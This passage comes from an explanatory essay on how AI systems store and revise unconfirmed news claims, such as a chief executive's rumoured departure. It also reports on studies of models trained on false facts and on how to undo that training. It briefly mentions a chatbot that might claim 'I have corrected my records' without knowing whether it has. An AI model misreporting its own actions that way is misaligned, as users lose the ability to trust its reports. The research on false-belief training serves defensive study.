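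This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the false capitals were the true capitals of other countries in the set, which may have made them unusually hard to separate from the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. The researchers also tested other models and kinds of fact, but in those tests the correction harmed models that had never learned anything false.

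Developers can also intervene inside the model. Churina and colleagues copied internal activity from a clean version of a model into the version that had learned false answers, which restored up to 56.8% of the lost preferences for the truth. However, developers who have a clean version can simply go back to it, although they lose everything the model has learned since.

Users can do neither, but they can argue with the model or show it evidence. Arguing works less well once the model has learned a claim in training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained on thousands of documents asserting a false fact held to it better under pressure than models given it only in a prompt.

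Evidence worked better in the bushfire study. When the prompt explained the difference between the kinds of legal action, the models trained on the misleading posts no longer asserted arson arrests in any of the 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. The false story was presumably still in the weights, so the models could still have repeated it to a user whose prompt lacked the explanation.

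## How should a system store and revise a claim that is not yet settled?

A system that doesn't train on an unconfirmed claim still has to store it somewhere, or it cannot connect the first report with the second. Suppose Anna Berg is chief executive of Halden Foods, an invented listed company. If chief executives stay for an average of six years (312 weeks), the chance that Berg leaves in a given week is 1 in 312, or odds of 1:311. On Monday an anonymous post announces that she has left. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the post raises the odds to 10:311, or 3%. On Tuesday a news agency reports the same thing from its own source, and a ratio of 50 raises the odds to 500:311, or 62%. On Friday Halden files an official notice, and a ratio of 1,000 raises the probability above 99.9%.

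Monday and Friday are easy cases. The designer's choice of policy matters most from Tuesday until Friday, when the claim is more likely true than false but far from certain.

### Four policies

The system could keep Berg's name until the company confirms the departure, or replace the name at once. Out of 1,000 agency reports like Tuesday's, about 617 would be true, so a system that ignored them all would keep naming 617 people who had left, while one that acted on them all would wrongly remove the other 383. By the earlier rule for recording claims, replacing the name is less harmful only if a false entry does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a missed departure.

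Ignoring a claim also throws away evidence. If the system had discarded Monday's post, Tuesday's report would have raised the probability only to 14%.

A third policy is to store the departure as a provisional claim beside the old value, which remains the current one. A fourth is to state it with attribution, for example "a news agency reports that Berg has left". A system can use both, because the third governs what it stores and the fourth governs what it tells people. On Monday it could store the post without mentioning it. A chatbot that attributes the claim but stores nothing gives a fair answer on Tuesday, but cannot notice on Wednesday that the agency has changed its report.

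Attributing a claim to its source works less well when software has to act on the claim, since a letter, for example, needs one addressee. The system can then pause and ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. An agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

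### Records or weights?

A designer can keep changeable facts in records that the model retrieves or leave them in its weights. Records are much easier to correct. When Halden files its notice, one edit changes every later answer that uses the record, and the old entry can keep its source and dates. Since August 2026, Claude users have been able to see, edit and delete what it remembers about them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Nobody can do that with a fact in the weights. When Tian and Rizoiu tried to train over false capitals, one model became worse at using the true ones.

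But a record helps only if the system retrieves it. For example, ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture because it did not search. Lai and Huang's tests showed that knowledge in the weights also helps protect a model from false documents, so a model that had learned nothing about chief executives would be more likely to accept a forged record about one.

It therefore makes sense to use both, with the record deciding the current value and the weights helping to judge whether the record is plausible. Anthropic has done something like this with the American presidency. Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt, the text it receives before the user's first message, included a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency. daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* reports that the company removed it in April 2026 because the newer model's training covered the fact. Opus 4.6's training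 data already ran to August 2025, seven months after Trump took office. Anthropic may have kept the note because a few months of coverage do not easily outweigh years of text about his predecessor.

### What a revisable record contains

The table shows what the system might hold about Berg's departure on Tuesday afternoon.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anna Berg has left her post as chief executive of Halden Foods |
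| Sources | News agency, citing a board member (ratio 50); anonymous post (ratio 10) |
| Time learned | Monday 09:20; agency report added Tuesday 14:10 |
| Validity period | Start unknown, no end |
| Status | Provisional, 62% |
| Review date | Next Monday, or when Halden files a notice |
| Claims that depend on it | Who is running Halden; who should receive Thursday's letter |

The system needs separate fields for when it received a claim and the period in which the claim is true. Friday's notice might announce that Berg will leave at the end of the month, in which case she would still be chief executive on Saturday, even though the system had already recorded that she was leaving.

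The status field should distinguish a superseded claim, which was true until something changed, from a withdrawn one, which has lost its support. For example, "Berg is chief executive" becomes superseded if she leaves, while "Berg has left" becomes withdrawn if the agency retracts its story. Companies face a related problem with their own disclosures. *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information*, by the law firm Venable, examines cases in which American courts found that a company had a duty to update a disclosure that was accurate when it was made.

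A review date is most useful when it falls just after new evidence is due. Venable notes that stock exchanges generally require listed companies to disclose important information promptly, and American companies normally have four business days to file notice of a chief executive's departure. Suppose 95% of real departures produce a filing by then. If none has appeared by the following Monday, the missing filing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and lowers the claim's probability from 62% to 7%. The system should then stop mentioning the agency's report as current news, even though nobody has denied it.

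Checking a record is also different from changing it. A United States government web standard, *Content timeliness indicator*, uses separate labels for a page's publication, update and review dates. Under it, agencies should change the "updated" date only when the content changes in a way that matters to readers. With the same rule, a system that checks Berg's entry and finds nothing new would change only the review date, so a search program that ranks recent documents higher would not treat the check as new information.

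The system should store the current value in its own field, not only in prose. *The Currency of Wiki Articles* defines currency as whether an article still describes the present state of its subject, and notes that many methods can assess and improve this for structured data but only a few can for text. A program can compare the name in a field with the name in a filing much more easily than it can find every sentence that assumes Berg is in charge.

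### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support goes

The last field in the table, for dependent claims, comes from older AI research. In the 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a program that stored the reasons for each belief with the belief. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) explains that these recorded reasons let a program update its beliefs step by step when somebody retracts a hypothesis, and show which assumptions support any particular belief. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) gives a fuller account. Doyle later preferred the term "reason maintenance", which is more accurate because the program does not check whether anything is true.

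The division of labour is simple. One program draws conclusions and passes each one on with its justification. The truth maintenance system then works out which conclusions have support. Take three claims:

1. Berg has left Halden. The reason is the agency's report.
2. The finance director is running Halden. The reasons are claim 1 and a company rule that the finance director stands in for an absent chief executive.
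3. Thursday's letter should go to the finance director. The reason is claim 2.

A claim is "in" if it has at least one justification that holds, and "out" otherwise. If the agency withdraws its report, claim 1 loses its only justification and goes out, followed by claim 2 and then claim 3. The company rule stays in because it never depended on the report.

Suppose Halden had also announced that the finance director was covering for Berg during her sick leave. Claim 2 would then have a second justification, so claims 2 and 3 would stay in when claim 1 went out. A cruder program that deleted everything it had derived from the agency's report would address the letter to the wrong person.

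A justification can also require that another claim be out. For example, the system can hold "Berg is chief executive" because Halden appointed her and "Berg has left" is out. When "Berg has left" comes in, "Berg is chief executive" goes out, but it returns automatically if "Berg has left" later loses its support.

The AGM model described earlier would handle the withdrawal differently, because it gives up as few beliefs as it can and keeps no record of where they came from. Claim 2 is consistent with Berg still being in office, since a finance director can run a company for other reasons, so the model could remove claim 1 and keep claim 2 without any support. Shapiro (1998) regards belief revision and truth maintenance as essentially the same operation and proposes uniting their literatures. For news, however, recording the reasons makes a practical difference, because sources often withdraw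 reports without replacing them.

Doyle's program holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it has to switch sets and recalculate to explore a different assumption. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published an assumption-based version that labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it. Claim 2 would have two sets, one with the agency's report and the company rule, and one with only the sick-leave announcement. The system can then compare, side by side, what follows if the agency is right and what follows if it is wrong. This suits unsettled claims, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty independent reports that could each be right or wrong allow 2^20 combinations, more than a million.

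Neither system uses probabilities in its basic form, so a designer has to decide whether a claim at 62% counts as "in". One remedy is to store each report's likelihood ratio and recalculate the claim's probability when a report disappears. For instance, if the company rule applies in 90% of departures, claim 2 gets a probability of about 56% from that rule.

The larger difficulty for language models is establishing the links between claims and their sources. Doyle's program received a justification with every conclusion, whereas a language model may draw on a dozen pages to write a paragraph, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that shaped the text. Developers can log every record that was in the context when the model wrote each passage. If a report were later withdrawn, the system would flag some passages that never used it, but it would miss fewer affected passages than a search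 for citations would.

### From rumour to filing, and back

With records and justifications in place, the Halden claim could develop as follows.

| Stage | Probability that Berg has left | What the system stores | What it says about who runs Halden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | 0.3% | Berg as the current value | Anna Berg |
| Anonymous post | 3% | The post, as unconfirmed | Anna Berg |
| Agency report | 62% | The departure, as provisional; Berg's entry as disputed | Anna Berg is the last chief executive the company has announced, but a news agency reported on Tuesday that she has left |
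| Official filing | Over 99.9% | The departure, as settled; an end date for Berg | The successor named in the filing, with the date of the change |

If a user asks on Monday about the rumour, the system can say that it has found one anonymous post and no confirmation. It has no reason to mention the post to everyone who asks for the name.

If the agency withdraws its report on Wednesday, the system's response depends on the reason. If the editors can no longer confirm what the board member said, the system removes the ratio of 50 and the probability returns to 3%. It does the same if the agency admits that it took the story from Monday's post, because the report was never independent evidence. If the agency has found Berg at her desk, that is new evidence against the departure, and the probability should fall well below 3%.

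The system then marks the departure as withdrawn and clears the dispute from Berg's entry, and the truth maintenance system removes the resulting conclusions about who the finance director and the letter's addressee are. The system should keep the withdrawn record because a website may republish Tuesday's story next week, and Yadav's memory program showed how easily an old statement can be mistaken for a new change. If somebody has already sent the letter, software can only notify the sender that a follow-up is needed. A chatbot that logged its answers could also notify the people who asked on Tuesday.

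A provisional claim should stay out of training data at least until its review date, because once a developer has trained a model on the claim, they cannot revise it the way they could revise a stored record.

A withdrawal after Friday's filing would matter much less, because the filing and the anonymous post alone give odds of 10,000:311, or a 97% probability. In practice, a genuine filing would settle the question without either report.

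### Living reviews, GRADE and a breaking-news flag

Medicine has a working model for claims that stay unsettled for years. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, publishes living systematic reviews, which are updated as new studies appear. Reviewers search for new studies at set intervals, often every month, and tell readers when they last searched. Cochrane reserves the format for questions that matter to decisions, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer. An AI system could use the same conditions to decide which records to check often, and the claim about Berg's departure would meet them for about a week.

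Many of these reviews rate their conclusions with GRADE, which writers of clinical guidelines also use. GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the level for a risk of bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, indirect evidence, or signs that researchers left studies unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large. Raters record their reasons along with the level, so if one trial turns out to be fraudulent, a reader can see which judgements need redoing, which a score of 62% alone would not show.

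GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would otherwise die, much as a station can pass on an unconfirmed flood warning.

Living reviews also show a danger in repeated checking. When no effect exists, researchers who test accumulating data five times at the usual 5% level, and announce a finding as soon as one test is significant, will report an effect about 14% of the time. An AI system could make the same mistake if it settled a claim the first time it crossed a threshold and never rechecked it, so the system needs a way to return settled claims to provisional status.

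Ratings like GRADE's take experts many hours, but some markers can be set automatically. *What is Breaking News* describes one from Wikimedia Enterprise, the branch of Wikimedia that supplies Wikipedia's data in bulk to companies that reuse it. A program looks for new and probably newsworthy events as volunteers write about them across Wikipedia's language editions, then sets a true-or-false field in the data. A company with its own copy of the dataset can find the flagged items immediately.

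The flag applies to the whole article, so it cannot show which statements are doubtful. An hour after an earthquake, the magnitude may be nearly settled while the death toll is wrong. A reuser should fetch a flagged page again soon and attribute any details that may change. Rejecting flagged articles would make a system miss the events its users are asking about.

### What developers tell their models

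Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt in its apps gives Claude up-to-date information, such as which models the company currently offers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about a suspension related to export controls. According to the notice, the events came after Claude's cutoff, so Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Claude should confirm them if a user asks and should not deny that the suspension happened. It should look for newer information when it can search, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website.

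This short text has much of what a provisional record needs, including a source, a warning that it may be out of date and a place to check. A similar notice would have stopped ChatGPT from denying the Caracas raid, but someone would have had to write it within hours. For unexpected events, a general instruction not to treat missing knowledge as evidence that an event didn't happen would be more useful than a list.

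Anthropic's prompt updates do not reach developers who build on Claude through its API. The same model could therefore confirm an event in Anthropic's app and deny it in another company's product. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the prompt it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Outsiders cannot read the versions for chats with search, where a fetched page can contradict what the model learned in training.

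OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as preparation for models that must use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the spec's five core values is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section covers memories, files and search results. According to KIberblick, a model should weigh the usefulness of such material against the risk that it is stale, and should separate what a user said from what the model inferred. It should also never tell users that it has stored or deleted something unless it knows this. That last rule matters after a claim is withdrawn, because a chatbot can easily write "I have corrected my records"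 without knowing whether it has.

The October 2025 version included an example closer to the Halden case, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's preferred answer attributes the interest to reports, offers possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marked as violations an answer that stated the reason as fact and one that dismissed everything as speculation. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. An attributed answer is hard to place in this ranking, because "a news agency reports that Berg has left" is accurate whether or not she has.

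Under the same version, models were to avoid percentages unless a user asked for them. A user would therefore hear about the agency but not the 62%. Naming the source at least gives the user a way to check it, unlike giving a percentage alone.

OpenAI has since changed the document several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The difference between false and unsupported matters for news, since a question such as "Why did Berg leave?" may rest on a premise that is true but too recent for the model to know. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Changed bank details are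 an easy case by this standard, because almost everyone would check. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so the document is better evidence of the company's aims than of what ChatGPT does.

### Lost labels and the cost of review

A provisional label helps only if it is copied along with the claim, and writers tend to drop qualifications when they reword a text. A user who reads that an agency has reported Berg's departure may type "Berg has left" into the company wiki. Putting the attribution inside the sentence helps a little, because someone has to delete it deliberately. A stronger remedy is to have documents display the value from the record instead of copying it, as Wikipedia's articles did with the Tōhoku death toll. That can work inside one company, but not across the open web.

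Labelling a claim as doubtful doesn't make people forget it, so a system that told them about every rumour with a 3% chance of being true would do harm, however well it worded each answer. This is a good reason to store weak claims without mentioning them.

Reviewing records costs effort, but the earlier formula for changeable facts can limit it. If facts of some kind change at rate λ, and the designer will tolerate a chance r that a record has gone out of date, the time between reviews is

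t = −ln(1 − r) / λ

For chief executives, with λ at 1/312 per week and r at 5%, the interval is 16 weeks. A system with records on 10,000 chief executives would make 625 checks a week and find about 32 changes, so roughly 19 checks in 20 would find no change. Watching for official filings would catch most changes sooner and with less work, and the scheduled checks would catch the rest.

Some reviews will not happen, because a project ends or its budget runs out. The safest default is for the system to stop using a provisional claim in answers if its review date passes without a review. Otherwise it would keep repeating abandoned rumours indefinitely, with labels that nobody was maintaining.

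### Who chooses the trusted sources?

The designer's choice of ratios (10, 50 and 1,000) largely determined what the system said about Berg. If the designer had given the agency a ratio of 5, Tuesday's probability would have been 14%, and the system might not have mentioned the report. By setting such ratios, a company whose chatbot answers millions of people would in effect be deciding which outlets can make something known. It would have this power even if every source were genuine, so forged sources are a separate danger.

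Wikipedia's ratings of sources have caused bitter arguments. *Who Gets to Define What's "Reliable" on Wikipedia?*, by Beutler Ink, a consultancy that works on Wikipedia, describes the Media Research Center's accusation that the site was "blacklisting" conservative media, which followed criticism from Elon Musk and the Manhattan Institute. The accusation does not show that the ratings are wrong, but Wikipedia's critics can at least read the list and the discussions behind it, while chatbot users usually cannot see how a chatbot ranks its sources. The problem is more acute with Anthropic's notice about export controls, because the company was describing a dispute that concerned its own products.

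Designers could replace some of this discretion with measured track records. But measuring a record requires a list of claims already known to be true or false, and if the trusted outlets supply that list, they will score well whether or not they are accurate. Company filings, election results and match scores mostly avoid this problem, since people with opposed interests accept them. They work well for rating reports about chief executives but poorly for reports about a riot, where officials may themselves be wrong, as they were after Hurricane Katrina.

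For disputed events, a record can hold several accounts with their sources and leave the status open. Publishing the list of trusted sources, with reasons and a way to appeal, would let outsiders find mistakes in it. Letting users edit the list would give more people control over it, but some would add unreliable sites like Thomas Germain's.
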